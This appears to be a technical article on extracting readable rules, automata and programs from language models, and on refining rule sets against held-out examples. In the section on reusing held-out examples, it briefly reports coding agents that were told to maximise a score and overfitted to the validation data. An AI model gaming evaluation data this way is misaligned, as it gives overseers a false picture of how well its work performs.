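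Three words of context allow 13 distinct rules, and six allow 233. For every next word in a set of held-out stories, Nguyen worked out what each rule predicted and selected the one whose probabilities were closest to the model's. In one example, a story had reached "Roxy loved to". The model's top prediction was "play", and so was that of the best-fitting rule, whose pattern was a full stop, any word, and "loved to". (The story actually continued with "climb".)

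The table shows how often the rule and the model had the same top prediction, with up to seven tokens of context.

| How the program picks the rule | TinyStories | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Best fit among all rules | 78.9% | 67.7% |
| Best fit, without wildcards | 71.2% | 59.0% |
| Best fit, using only unbroken runs of recent words | 65.2% | 52.7% |
| Longest run found in the training text | 56.7% | 43.9% |

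The headline figures, 79% and 68%, come from the first row. They are higher than one might expect, since the models' own top predictions matched the actual next word only 69.6% and 54.9% of the time.

Some of that agreement is due to chance, however, because with hundreds of rules to choose from, one will sometimes happen to match the model's prediction. Nguyen gives the extreme case of a set with one rule for every word in the vocabulary, each always predicting its own word. The best-fitting rule would then agree with the model 100% of the time, but we would learn nothing about the model from it.

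To rule this out, Nguyen also compared the full sets of probabilities, using a distance that runs from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for predictions with no words in common. On TinyStories, the average distance fell from 0.738 with one token of context to 0.274 with seven. So the longer rules do fit better, although the rule and the model still assign more than a quarter of the probability to different words, on average.

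Other evidence suggests that transformers do something like this counting. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) found small sets of weights that are necessary and sufficient for predicting a word from the one before it. But counting is more prominent early in training. The predictions of Nguyen's model first moved towards the rules with four or fewer tokens of context, then away from them as training continued.

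### Why the best-fitting rule is not a generator

The program selects the best-fitting rule after seeing the model's prediction. Suppose that, after "the tired dog", the model gives "slept" a probability of 0.50 and "barked" 0.20. The closest rule is then the one that keeps all three words. If the model had instead given "slept" 0.06 and "barked" 0.28, the closest rule would be the one that drops "tired". The context is the same in both cases, so a person can't tell from it which rule to apply. Choosing the rule requires the model's prediction, and a program that already has that prediction doesn't need the rule.

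Nguyen describes the rules as descriptive rather than explanatory. A description finds a rule that matches a particular prediction after the model has made it. An explanation would give a reason for the match, so that one could say in advance which rule would apply and when. A usable generator needs at least a way to choose the rule in advance, but Nguyen's rules have readable actions without readable conditions for when to apply them.

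Unlike the other methods in the table, back-off, in the last row, has a condition. It finds the longest run of recent words, up to seven, that occurs anywhere in the training text, and predicts the next word from the counts for that run. Anyone could follow it by hand, given enough time, and it could write text without a neural network. It agreed with the model on 57% of next words in TinyStories and 44% in Wikipedia. On Wikipedia, extending the context from three tokens to seven raised agreement by only one percentage point.

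Nguyen found that when five copies of the model, each trained on the same data in a different order, made similar predictions for a context, a counting rule usually fitted well, even if the context was rare. A builder could use this agreement to decide which predictions rules can safely replace, but would need to run five neural networks to measure it.

Even a high rate of agreement per word becomes a low one per sentence. Assume that the rules agree with the model at the same rate for every word, and that each agreement is independent of the others. The chance of reproducing a whole sentence is then the rate multiplied by itself once per word:

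| Agreement per word | Ten words | Twenty words |
|---|---|---|
| 57% | 0.4% | 0.001% |
| 79% | 9% | 0.9% |
| 95% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% |

The independence assumption is certainly wrong. Agreement probably clusters, because some sentences are predictable throughout. Choosing a different word from the model's isn't always a mistake either, since a tired dog could "rest" or "sleep". But Nguyen measured agreement using a correct story as the context at every step, whereas a working generator has to continue from its own words. After one odd choice, it is predicting from a context that the model might never have produced.

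The short window is a bigger problem for anyone who wants accurate text. For example, after back-off writes "Aromi is a Chinese restaurant in the city centre near", its window holds only the last seven words, "Chinese restaurant in the city centre near". The restaurant's name and the record are both outside the window. The program can only continue with the landmark that most often followed those seven words in its training text, so it will write a fluent sentence with an invented location.

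Counting inside the prompt would help with this, but Nguyen's rules use only the training text. *In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied transformers that had to learn a new artificial language from 10 to 20 example strings in the prompt. A large transformer's predictions were closer to those of a simple counting program than to the true probabilities of the language, with average distances of 0.21 and 0.36 on the same scale from 0 to 1. The program took the last two symbols and counted which symbol came next wherever that pair had appeared earlier in the prompt.

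A rule of this kind is easy to read: find the last place where these two words occurred, and copy the word that came next. If the prompt contains "near the Crown Plaza Hotel", the rule can copy the name even if the name never appeared in the training text. But the closest imitation Akyürek and colleagues found, at a distance of 0.16, used a small neural network to decide how much weight to give each count, so here too the choice between rules was not reduced to a simple rule.

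The rules are also harder to read, because Nguyen's few hundred simple patterns rely on counts that fill databases. TinyStories has 480 million tokens, so patterns of up to eight tokens would need at most nearly four billion rows. An editor could look up and change any row, but changing the count for "barked" after "the dog" would affect every story with a dog in it.

*The COUNT* (2026) instead uses such a table as an extra input to a neural language model. The table stores the most frequent continuations of many word sequences, but the network still generates the text.

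### Rules for what attention responds to

One way to find the missing conditions is to look inside the network. In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) tried this with GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model. They studied its attention heads, which bring information from earlier words to the current one.

The numbers inside a network rarely mean anything one at a time. Researchers therefore train a second network to break them down into features, which are patterns of activity that ideally correspond to something recognisable, such as car-related text. The usual way to interpret a feature is to read the passages that activate it most and guess what they have in common. Friedman and colleagues wanted explicit rules instead, and describe three kinds:

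- A skip-gram rule activates a feature when one thing appears somewhere before another. Their illustration is a Canadian city followed later by "speaks", which makes "English" more likely.
- An absence rule blocks that effect. If the city is Montreal, "English" should not get the same boost.
- A counting rule depends on how often something appears. One feature in the first layer tends to respond more strongly when the word "games" occurs several times.

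To extract skip-gram rules for a feature, they calculate two scores directly from the network's weights:

value score(k) = d_kᵀ W_Vᵀ u

attention score(q, k) = d_qᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K d_k

Here u is the vector for the feature to be explained, d_k and d_q represent features of an earlier word and of the current word, and the W matrices are the attention head's weights. The value score measures how strongly the earlier word would activate u if the head attended to it. The attention score measures how strongly the current word directs attention to the earlier one. Both scores must be high for a rule to be good.

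With 24,576 input features, there are about 600 million possible pairs, so the program narrows them down:

1. It takes the 100 earlier-word features with the highest value scores.
2. For each of these, it takes the 100 current-word features with the highest attention scores, which leaves 10,000 pairs.
3. It ranks the pairs, either by multiplying the two scores or by estimating from a small set of texts how much each pair affects u.
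4. It keeps the top pairs and predicts that u will be active whenever at least one of them occurs.

A single pair of words, "If" earlier in the text and "then" at the current position, explains most of the activity of one feature in the first layer. Another feature, which responds to text about vehicles, needs a longer list of pairs that is still easy to understand. Friedman and colleagues report that around 100 skip-gram rules describe a majority of features well. Features in later layers need more rules than those in early layers, and the rules fit them less closely.

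Absence rules were common, appearing in over a quarter of the features even in the first layer. One feature responds to the end of a web address, where "://" comes before "com". If "twitter" also appears, it draws attention away from "://", and the feature does not activate. A person reading only the passages that activate this feature would see many web addresses and could easily miss that none were for Twitter. Friedman and colleagues confirmed the effect by inserting distracting words of this kind at the start of texts. The response weakened as they added more copies.

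The test of how well the rules fit was fairly easy to pass, because it compared the passages that activated a feature most strongly with randomly chosen passages that didn't activate it at all. Few random passages are near misses, such as an "If" and a "then" that belong to different sentences, so a much too broad rule can still score well. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge this. They also assume, for simplicity, that one feature per word is enough, although the distance between two words may matter too.

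These rules can't yet generate text, because they predict when an internal feature is active, and the model needs many further steps to get from there to a word. In later layers, the rules refer to other features that may have no readable description. Describing the attention heads of GPT-2 small, a model that was small even in 2019, would also take about 29 million rules. That assumes 100 rules for each of the 2,048 features that Friedman and colleagues looked for in each of the 144 heads. The feed-forward layers, which process each word between the attention steps, would still need describing.

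### From automata to whole programs

People were extracting rules from neural networks long before transformers existed, and much of the early work aimed to produce automata. An automaton has a fixed list of states and moves from one to another with each symbol it reads, so a person can draw a small one as a diagram. In 1996, Omlin and Giles obtained automata by dividing the range of each of a network's internal numbers into intervals and treating each combination of intervals as a state. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) tried this on larger networks in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, and it often produced more than 60,000 states.

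Their own method builds the automaton by testing whether the network accepts particular strings. It proposes an automaton that fits the results, searches for a string that the automaton and the network classify differently, and uses each such counterexample to improve the automaton. For networks that had learned simple artificial languages, this usually produced small, highly accurate automata within 30 seconds.

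The search for counterexamples can also expose errors that testing misses. One network trained to recognise simple email addresses made no errors on 40,000 training strings or 2,000 test strings, but the search soon found that it accepted the invalid address "25.net". *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) applied the approach to transformers, and notes that proving a network and an automaton equivalent is generally intractable, so a search that finds no disagreement doesn't show that none exists.

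Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav then turned to networks that predict the next symbol. *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples* (2019) gave each state of the automaton its own set of probabilities. This reproduced three small artificial languages perfectly. But on six harder datasets, from fields such as natural language, software and biology, the automaton's top prediction differed from the network's 30% to 65% of the time. Plain tables of counts, made from the networks' own output, differed only 8% to 44% of the time.

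The tables did better than Nguyen's back-off partly because their task was easier, with at most 60 symbols to choose from. Even so, the best tables had between about 45,000 and 190,000 entries. The automata had about 5,000 states, the limit Weiss and colleagues had set, so both are too large for anyone to read in full.

Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, can also approximate a neural network. *CX-ToM* (2021), a paper on explaining image recognition, mentions trees that do this only for inputs close to a given one. Such a tree can be short because it covers only those inputs, but a generator for open-ended text would need a new tree for almost every sentence.

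*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) presents the most complete translation so far. It translates transformers into RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. The method first rewrites the whole network as a faithful but enormous program, whose size grows exponentially with the size of the network. It then removes every part that makes no real difference to the output and replaces complicated operations with simple ones, such as "attend to the same symbol".

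They count the result as faithful if, for at least 90% of inputs, the program's top prediction matches the network's at every position that matters. This is much stricter than Nguyen's measure, which scores each word separately. The finished program also contains its own conditions, so it can run without the network.

The method often worked on small transformers that had learned a task well enough to handle inputs longer than those they were trained on. The extracted programs were short and sensible. One found the most common symbol by counting, and another tracked open brackets. The method failed on transformers that couldn't handle longer inputs, and Huang and colleagues suspect that these networks contain no simple program. All the tasks were artificial, and it is still unknown how much of a model of English is program-like. *Weights to Code* (2026) avoids part of the difficulty by extracting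 programs from a specially designed "Discrete Transformer", but that doesn't help with existing ordinary language models.

### Copies that match only on familiar data

A simplified copy can agree with a network almost perfectly in tests and still behave differently on other inputs. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, using small transformers that had learned to close brackets in the right order. They reduced the attention head's representation of each bracket to as few as four numbers and left the rest of the network unchanged.

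On familiar arrangements of brackets, the copy matched the original's predictions nearly 100% of the time. On new arrangements, the original was still almost always right, but the copy often disagreed with it. The simplification had preserved coarse information, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth, which was enough for the familiar arrangements, but the new ones required finer distinctions.

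Another simplification, which made the head attend only to the most relevant bracket, erred in the opposite direction. This copy matched the original in every test except one with deeper nesting than in training, where it did slightly better. Someone who had studied the copy would therefore have overestimated how well the original network handled deep nesting.

The problem also appeared in a more practical task, predicting the next character of computer code. The transformers were trained on Java, and their simplified copies matched them less closely on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gap was largest when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one attention head reduced agreement on such names to 75% for Java and to as little as 61% for the other languages. The gap was smaller for spaces and common keywords, which depend mostly on nearby text.

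These copies were still neural networks, and Friedman and colleagues changed only one component at a time. Replacing an entire model with rules simplifies it far more, so larger divergences seem likely. Restaurant descriptions also depend on names that must be repeated exactly.

*Position* (2026) recommends testing for shortcuts by changing the data so that the supposed mechanism should still work but any shortcut would fail. Rules that match the model's behaviour on such a test may still work differently from the model, because two systems can compute the same answer in different ways. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats as an open problem what evidence would be enough to show that a readable stand-in works in the same way as the original.

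## Refining and pruning rules against held-out examples

The first draft of a rule set always contains mistakes, and the quickest fix is usually to add an exception. If a template describes Le Jardin, a French restaurant, as Chinese, a builder can add a line that prints "French" whenever the name is Le Jardin. The template can still make the same mistake with other French restaurants, and a few hundred such exceptions make the rules unreadable.

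*RELAY* (2026) describes a better kind of repair, in a system that gets old software to compile again. One project lacked the right toolchain, the set of programs that compiles the code. The system's rule reads the missing toolchain's name from the file path that failed and installs it, whereas an exception would have named that one toolchain. The rule recovered 22 cases in seven projects.

*RuleChef* (Kovács, Verdha and Recski, 2026) describes a system meant to turn a rough draft into general rules of this kind. A language model writes and revises the rules, which then run without it. RuleChef labels and extracts text but does not generate it, so its scores don't show how well a generator would write. Its procedure could still work for templates or code if the builder can score the output.

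### One round of refinement

In the main test, the rules must find personal information, such as names, dates and case numbers, in decisions of the European Court of Human Rights. Human annotators had already marked this information. The rules are regular expressions (search patterns). One matches "no." followed by four to six digits, a slash and two to four digits, so it finds the case number in "no. 6210/73".

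Kovács and colleagues cut the decisions into passages of at most 600 characters and used 1,000 of them for learning. The program keeps a fifth of these as held-out examples, which the model never sees. It then works as follows:

1. The model writes a first set of rules from a description of the task and some marked passages. The program rejects patterns that don't run or that match almost anything.
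2. The program runs the rules and compares the results with the right answers.
3. It groups the failures by kind: information the rules missed, text they wrongly marked, and text they marked as the wrong type.
4. The model receives the size of each group, a few examples from each, and the current rules with their scores. It writes a patch, which can add, change or delete rules.
5. The program tries the patched rules on the held-out passages and keeps the patch only if the results hold up.

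An early rule set can fail thousands of times, too often to list every failure in a prompt, so the failures have to be grouped. A model given several similar failures together is also more likely to change the pattern than to add an exception for one case. For example, one group contains 84 missed codes, including the two case numbers in "nos. 6210/73 and 6877/75". The pattern above misses the first because "nos." has an extra letter, and the second because it has no "no." directly before it.

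*Trace2Policy* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) groups errors by whether a rule is missing, a rule is wrong, or two rules conflict. Its system judges claims about damaged parcels for a large Chinese delivery company. In one round, six errors had only two causes, and two changes fixed four of the errors.

A text generator can fail in similar ways. Missed information corresponds to an omission, and wrongly marked text corresponds to an addition. Text marked as the wrong type resembles a value in the wrong role, such as when the generator gives a hotel's area as the restaurant's.

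### What the held-out test adds

RuleChef judges a patch by two numbers. Precision is the share of the rules' answers that are right, and recall is the share of the right answers that the rules find. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The program keeps a patch if F1 on the held-out passages does not fall, or if precision rises. The software's documentation, KR Labs' *Learning & Refinement*, gives a tolerance of 0.5% for F1. Kovács and Recski both work at KR Labs.

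These conditions are fairly lenient. Several patches that each cause a loss of slightly less than 0.5% could together cause a noticeable one. A patch that deletes useful but imperfect rules could also pass, because precision would rise even as recall fell sharply. In a text generator, a patch could meet the same condition by leaving out facts that are hard to express. A builder who cares about omissions should set a minimum for recall too.

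Even so, the held-out test made a large difference. Kovács and colleagues added the parts of the system one at a time and measured F1 separately for two groups of information. "Format" covers codes, dates and quantities, which follow regular patterns. "Meaning" covers people, places, organisations and the like.

| Version | Format F1 | Meaning F1 | Rules | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no refinement | 74.2 | 7.4 | 31 | 8 |
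| Refinement without the held-out test | 63.2 | 38.2 | 38 | 12 |
| Held-out test added | 83.5 | 44.4 | 36 | 14 |
| Coordinator added, 3 rounds | 80.9 | 35.9 | 21 | 19 |
| Coordinator, 8 rounds | 81.7 | 47.8 | 9 | 33 |

Refinement without the test made the format rules worse than the first draft, because the model wrote patterns that suited the failures it had seen. Adding the test raised their F1 by 20 points. Each result comes from a single run, and repeated runs differed by about 3 points even for the format group. The 20-point gain is therefore very unlikely to be noise, though the smaller differences in the table may be.

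The coordinator is a language model that reads the results after each round and advises on the next patch. It can also criticise individual rules and audit the whole set, merging overlapping rules and removing harmful ones. According to KR Labs' *Coordinator*, the program reverses an audit's changes if performance drops. With eight rounds of coordination, the number of rules fell from 36 to 9, while the scores stayed about the same or improved slightly. But the nine rules cover eight types of information, so some are probably long patterns, and nine long patterns may be no easier to read than 36 short ones.

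The finished rules take 0.6 milliseconds per passage, compared with about 1.5 seconds for prompting the same model. They beat that model on the format group but not on the meaning group. On 127 complete court decisions, a set of 22 rules found 72% of the personal information, while a neural network fine-tuned for the task found 92%. The rules' 28% miss rate would be unacceptable for anonymising documents without a human check.

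Zha and colleagues report that an experienced practitioner replaced their 62 rules with a decision tree of four without running this test. Accuracy fell to 66.8%, below the 70.3% that language models averaged with no rules. However, they also found that switching off a check of this kind in the deployed version of their automated system raised accuracy on the finer categories by about 5 points.

Lango and Dušek's program-writing agents have no held-out set. They check each repair against the same set of tests that exposed the fault, so a repair that works only on those tests can pass. Holding out a fifth of the tests would be an easy improvement.

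### Reusing the same held-out examples

Held-out examples become less reliable the more often a builder uses them to make decisions. If a useless patch has a 10% chance of looking better by luck, the chance that at least one of 20 such patches looks better is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) discusses this problem in systems that repeatedly revise themselves, and notes that the damage is often smaller in practice than worst-case theory predicts.

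Overfitting to the held-out examples can still be serious when a model optimises hard for the score. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) describes coding agents that had access to the validation data, the equivalent of held-out examples here, and were instructed to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, their score was more than 10% better on those data than on fresh data.

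One remedy is to tell the model only whether the program accepted its patch. RuleChef reveals somewhat more, since its prompt includes each rule's precision on the held-out passages, but not the passages themselves. The builder also needs another set of examples that is not used for any decision. Kovács and colleagues kept 600 passages for this and used them to compute the F1 scores in the table.

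### Choosing between rules that disagree

When two rules match the same words but give different answers, RuleChef follows the rule with the higher priority, a number stored with each rule. If the priorities are equal, it prefers the rule with the better precision on the held-out passages.

Raw precision would favour rules that have hardly been in use. A rule that was right on both of its two matches has a precision of 100%, while one that was right 95 times out of 100 has only 95%, yet most people would trust the latter more. RuleChef therefore uses the Wilson lower bound, a cautious estimate of a rule's true precision:

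lower bound = [p + z²/(2n) − z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of matches that were right, n is the number of matches, and z sets the degree of caution. With the common choice of z = 1.96, the two rules come out as follows:

- 2 right out of 2: (1 + 0.960 − 0.960) / 2.921 ≈ 0.34
- 95 right out of 100: (0.95 + 0.019 − 0.047) / 1.038 ≈ 0.89

For a rule with no mistakes, the formula simplifies to n / (n + z²). Such a rule would need 31 matches to score higher than the one with 95 correct out of 100.

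One of RuleChef's rules for quantities matched only twice in the held-out passages, both times correctly. But the rule also matches case numbers such as "1432/03", and F1 for quantities on the test passages was only 5.7. The Wilson bound gave the rule a low rank, but rank matters only when another rule matches the same words. The case-number pattern requires a "no." in front, so probably no other rule matched a bare number. Rejecting every rule with a bound below, say, 0.5 would have prevented these errors but also lost some correct answers.

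In a text generator, the same formula could rank templates that fit the same record. The builder would count how often each template produced an acceptable sentence on held-out records, so that one with two lucky successes wouldn't outrank one that had succeeded many times.

### Removing rules that add nothing

RuleChef also tries leaving out each rule in turn. If F1 on the held-out passages doesn't fall, the rule goes.

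A builder who copies this step should measure again after every deletion. If two rules find exactly the same dates, removing either one alone has no effect, so a program that tested both before deleting anything would remove both and lose those dates.

Rare cases are harder to handle because a rule that never matches the held-out passages can't raise or lower F1 there. This test would remove such a rule, even if it is the only one for some unusual kind of information. KR Labs' *Evaluation & Feedback* calls rules that never match "dead rules". RuleChef's audit instructions are more careful. They tell the model to keep rules with no matches, since these may help on unseen text, and never to remove the only rule for a type.

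For a generator, the rare case might be a template for a restaurant with no name, or a predicate that occurs once in a thousand records. Zha and colleagues give a useful formula for how many examples a builder needs. To have a probability of at least 1 − δ of seeing a failure that affects a share ε of cases, the number of examples should be

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / ε

To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure at least once, a builder needs about 30 held-out examples if the failure affects one case in ten, and about 300 if it affects one in a hundred. These numbers apply when the examples are chosen at random. A builder who knows which combinations are rare can instead add some of each to the held-out set.

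### Repair with one sentence of feedback

People can spot faults that the scores don't explain. Kovács and colleagues read the court rules and wrote one sentence of feedback on each of three of them. For the quantity rule, they told the model never to match patterns like "1432/03", because those are case numbers. The model revised the rules in one round of two calls, which took 92 seconds.

| Type of information | F1 before | F1 after |
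|---|---|---|
| Quantities (feedback) | 5.7 | 35.6 |
| Codes (feedback) | 45.4 | 48.8 |
| People (feedback) | 53.4 | 54.0 |
| Dates (no feedback) | 85.1 | 85.1 |
| Demographic details (no feedback) | 40.4 | 37.7 |

The quantity score rose by about 30 points to 35.6, which is still poor. The other two repairs achieved little. F1 for demographic details, such as nationality and profession, fell by 2.7 points even though nobody had criticised those rules. This may be chance, or the model may have altered a rule it should have left alone. An acceptance test based on overall F1 can miss such a loss if another type improves by more. Checking each type separately and requiring a reason for any fall would be safer.

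### Learning from a model already in use

RuleChef can also learn without human labels by recording what an existing language model does. Kovács and colleagues tested this by sorting bank customers' questions into five subjects. The language model itself was right 98% of the time.

After observing 10 of the model's answers, RuleChef had 14 rules, which covered 20.5% of the test questions with 92.7% precision. After 50 answers, it had 40 rules, which answered 99 of the 200 test questions (49.5% coverage) and got 95 right (96% precision). Sending only the remaining questions to the model would roughly halve the number of calls to it. Most of the coverage came from the first 25 answers, and the last 25 added only 7 percentage points.

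Because this method distills the teacher model by copying its outputs, the rules will also reproduce its mistakes. That matters little when the teacher is right 98% of the time on a choice between five labels. But a generator that learned from logged texts would have to copy whole sentences, and any invented facts in them could end up in its templates.

Coverage can be uneven. KR Labs' *Benchmarks* reports a separate run that started from 25 labelled examples. The rules recognised 95% of questions about exchange rates, which nearly always contain those words, but only 22% of questions about payees the bank won't allow. They gave no wrong answers in that run, and KR Labs concluded that "rules never give wrong answers". That conclusion was too strong, because the run in Kovács and colleagues' paper had a precision of 97.6%.

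### Writing one rule at a time

RuleChef starts with a whole set of rules and revises it, whereas Kumar and colleagues' system adds one rule at a time and reweights the examples after each. It has no separate held-out test, but the model writes each rule from at most 100 sampled examples. With a large training set, the model therefore hasn't seen most of the examples used to judge a rule when it writes that rule.

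Kumar and colleagues based their system on SLIPPER, a 1999 rule learner that builds each rule by searching through simple conditions, such as whether a number exceeds a threshold. They kept SLIPPER's overall procedure but replaced the search with a language model, so comparing the two systems isolates the effect of that change unusually well. The tasks were to predict outcomes from tables of data, such as whether a customer will leave a phone company.

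When the language model and the rule learner SLIPPER could each use only 100 examples per rule, the language model had the lower error at all nine training-set sizes. With 1,200 training examples, its error was 22.5%, compared with 23.4% for SLIPPER. When SLIPPER could search all the data at once, it overtook the language model at around 500 examples. Adding statistics from the full data to the prompt put the language model ahead again at every size except 2,000. This version also beat five other established rule learners at every size where Kumar and colleagues compared them.

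These differences are small, but those on text were much larger. With 750 examples of spam and reviews, the average error was 16.4% for the language model and 26.0% for SLIPPER, even though both could only test whether words were present. The language model's advantage probably comes from background knowledge, since it can associate "dreadful" with bad reviews even if the word isn't in its sample. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the names in the tables with meaningless codes, the language model's average error rose from 22.7% to 23.8%.

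With 1,200 examples, asking for one rule at a time also gave a lower error (22.4%) than asking for all the rules at once (24.8%). This comparison slightly favours the gradual method, because rules requested together had to pass or fail as a whole. Removing the examples that a rule already covered before asking for another worked about as well as changing their weights. The choice of model also made little difference, as six models, including a small open one, finished within 1.5 points of each other. Rule sets typically had about 5 to 14 rules.

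Kumar and colleagues also compared RuleChef with their own system on the bank questions, using the same inexpensive model for both. With 200 training questions, their system had an error of 8.0% and RuleChef 39.7%. RuleChef did worse in all 50 runs, at every training set size.

The comparison puts RuleChef at somewhat of a disadvantage, because RuleChef is designed to leave a question unanswered when no rule applies. Kumar and colleagues gave those questions the most common label, which was usually wrong. RuleChef also did better in its developers' own test with a different model, where 39% of questions were wrong or unanswered, compared with 47% to 66% in Kumar and colleagues' runs. But these differences are too small to explain the whole gap. After the first few revisions, RuleChef had usually replaced its original rules with one broad pattern per subject, and the rules covered only about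 half of the questions. A shrinking rule set can therefore be a sign of poor coverage, which a builder should check before treating the smaller set as progress.

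## Whether people can read and change the rules

The usual argument for rules is that they are "interpretable". That word can mean at least four things:

- A person can read one rule and understand it.
- A person can trace a finished sentence to the rule that produced it.
- A person can predict what the generator will write for a new input.
- A person can change the generator's behaviour without breaking something else.

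A generator may meet only some of these conditions. People can read a TempLM template such as "[name] is a [food] restaurant in the [area]", and can trace a sentence to its template by matching the fixed words. But they can't be sure which sentence TempLM will write for a new restaurant, because BART chooses among several templates.

Researchers have tested whether people can trace the output of text generators of this kind to the rules and change those rules, but only with three programmers in total. They hardly checked whether the changes broke anything else. The best evidence on whether people can predict what rules will do comes from decision trees. Nobody seems to have measured how well people understand a single rule, perhaps because a template looks too simple to need a test.

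### Tracing a word to its line

Lango and Dušek asked two software engineers, one with two years of experience and the other with more than ten, to study the code that GPT-4.1 had written for their generator. The engineers then received 25 inputs with the resulting texts. Each text had one randomly highlighted word, and the engineers had to give the number of the line of code that produced it. An answer counted as correct if deleting that line removed the word from the text. Every answer was correct, and each took 9.6 seconds on average. The engineers described the code as fully understandable, though some parts did nothing and the rest could have been tidier.

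The deletion test is a little rough. In a long program, deleting a line that calls the function for a whole clause removes every word in that clause, so the test accepts that line as well as the one with the wording. The test can also reject a correct answer. For example, the small restaurant program first writes "Aromi is a restaurant" and then replaces it with "Aromi is a Chinese restaurant". The word "restaurant" in the final text comes from the later line, but deleting that line leaves the earlier sentence, which also contains the word.

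Twenty-five examples are also too few to rule out occasional failures. A problem has a 95% chance of showing up in them only if it affects at least about one word in nine.

Omissions are harder to trace because there is no word to highlight. If the text leaves out a restaurant's area, an engineer has to work out where the program should have written it, which may mean following the data through several functions.

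### The cost of reading everything

An engineer can trace a word without reading the whole program, but TempLM's guarantee against unsupported statements depends on someone reading every template. We assume 30 seconds per item, which should be enough to read a 20-word template and compare its fixed words with its fields.

| What there is to read | Items | Time |
|---|---|---|
| TempLM's restaurant templates | 500 | 4 hours |
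| Lango and Dušek's 16 programs | 2,700 lines | 23 hours |
| Warczyński and colleagues' rules from real examples | 3,408 | 28 hours |
| The same, plus rules from synthetic examples | 113,000 | 940 hours |

One person could read the templates in an afternoon, but the largest collection would take more than five months of full-time reading. That is a lot of reading, given that the synthetic examples barely improved the text.

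The figure for the programs is the least reliable. A template means the same thing whatever the other 499 contain, but a line of code may use a value that another function has changed. In the small restaurant program, the line that stores facts by predicate gives the restaurant the hotel's area only when the input also includes a fact about the hotel. A person reading one line at a time could easily miss that. But many lines of code are trivial and take a second or two to read.

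*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) calls a model simulatable if a person can go through every calculation behind an output in a reasonable time. It distinguishes the size of the whole model from the amount of computation needed for one output. Warczyński and colleagues' collection of rules is enormous, but a single text may need only one rule of about five lines, which is easy to work through by hand once a person has found it. Lango and Dušek's programs are much smaller overall, but generating a single text may use most of a program's functions.

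Both that paper and the 2019 survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* warn that rules aren't automatically transparent. According to the survey, a neural network with a single unit is simulatable, but a system with too many rules is not, however simple each rule is. That is true, but a single-unit network is too small to generate restaurant descriptions.

### Predicting what the rules will do

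In *Editable XAI*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested how well 43 students from 18 subjects could predict a system's answers. The system's rules were small decision trees, shown as flowcharts, that used four or five facts to choose between two answers, such as a high or low house price. Fifteen students could only read the trees, 14 wrote and edited their own, and another 14 did the same with software that suggested improvements. In each of three tasks, the students predicted the system's answers for 20 cases, first with the rules hidden and then with the rules in view.

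| Correct predictions, rules in view | Readers | Editors | Editors with suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 77.1% | 87.5% | 91.9% |
| House price | 61.9% | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Heart disease | 74.4% | 92.8% | 93.9% |

The readers did surprisingly badly even though they could see the flowchart. On house prices, it raised their score by only 0.3 percentage points, and random guessing would have scored about 50%. The flowcharts were simplified versions of a neural network, but they matched its answers about 97% of the time, so the simplification explains little of the readers' poor performance. In all three tasks, the editors predicted better with the rules hidden than the readers did with the rules visible.

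Chen and colleagues attribute this to the "generation effect", in which people learn material better when they produce it themselves. Another likely reason is that the readers had to predict rules that contradicted what they had just learned, while the editors were predicting rules they had written to fit their own views. The researchers taught every student a set of guidelines from one part of the data, but trained the readers' system on a different part. One reader complained that extra bedrooms could lower a house's price "when logically it should be high".

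People seem to be good at predicting their own rules. It is less clear whether editing a language model's rules would make them easier to predict, because nobody in the study started from rules that a language model had written.

Predicting a whole sentence may be harder than choosing between two answers. But if the conditions show which template applies, the reader only has to fill in the gaps. With a program, the reader may know which facts will appear but not their order or wording.

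### Repairs by programmers

Lango and Dušek's two engineers also repaired omissions. Human evaluators had found omissions in 6% of the 100 generated texts they checked, so there were about six to repair. The engineers could run the code but had no AI assistant. Nearly every repair took less than five minutes, and an evaluator found no omissions in the corrected texts. Lango and Dušek don't report checking whether the repairs changed any other texts.

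Warczyński and colleagues had a programmer repair five texts that contained invented facts, which took three minutes each on average. They then ran the automatic scores again, and none fell. This is somewhat reassuring, but an average over a whole test set hardly changes if a repair spoils two or three sentences.

In both studies, the programmers already knew which texts were wrong. In practice, finding the bad sentences may well take longer than fixing them. Neither study tested larger changes, such as adding the new data sources that SumTime's users wanted.

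### Correcting "a Italian restaurant"

Even a very small repair can spoil sentences that were fine before. Suppose a generator always puts "a" before the type of food. An editor notices "a Italian restaurant" and adds the same vowel test that the small restaurant program uses:

```python
article = "an" if food[0] in "AEIOU" else "a"
```

After the edit, the generator correctly writes "an Italian restaurant", but it also writes "an European restaurant", where it previously used the correct "a". The choice between "a" and "an" depends on the next word's first sound, not its first letter, and "European" starts with a "y" sound.

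The editor might then make an exception for words that start with "Eu" or "U". This corrects "European" and "Ukrainian" but produces "a Umbrian restaurant".

| Food | Always "a" | Vowel test | Vowel test with the exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | a | a | a |
| Italian | a (wrong) | an | an |
| European | a | an (wrong) | a |
| Ukrainian | a | an (wrong) | a |
| Umbrian | a (wrong) | an | a (wrong) |
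| Correct | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

The vowel test fixes two phrases and breaks two, so the total stays the same. Someone who checked only the total, as Warczyński and colleagues did with their automatic scores, would conclude that the edit did no harm.

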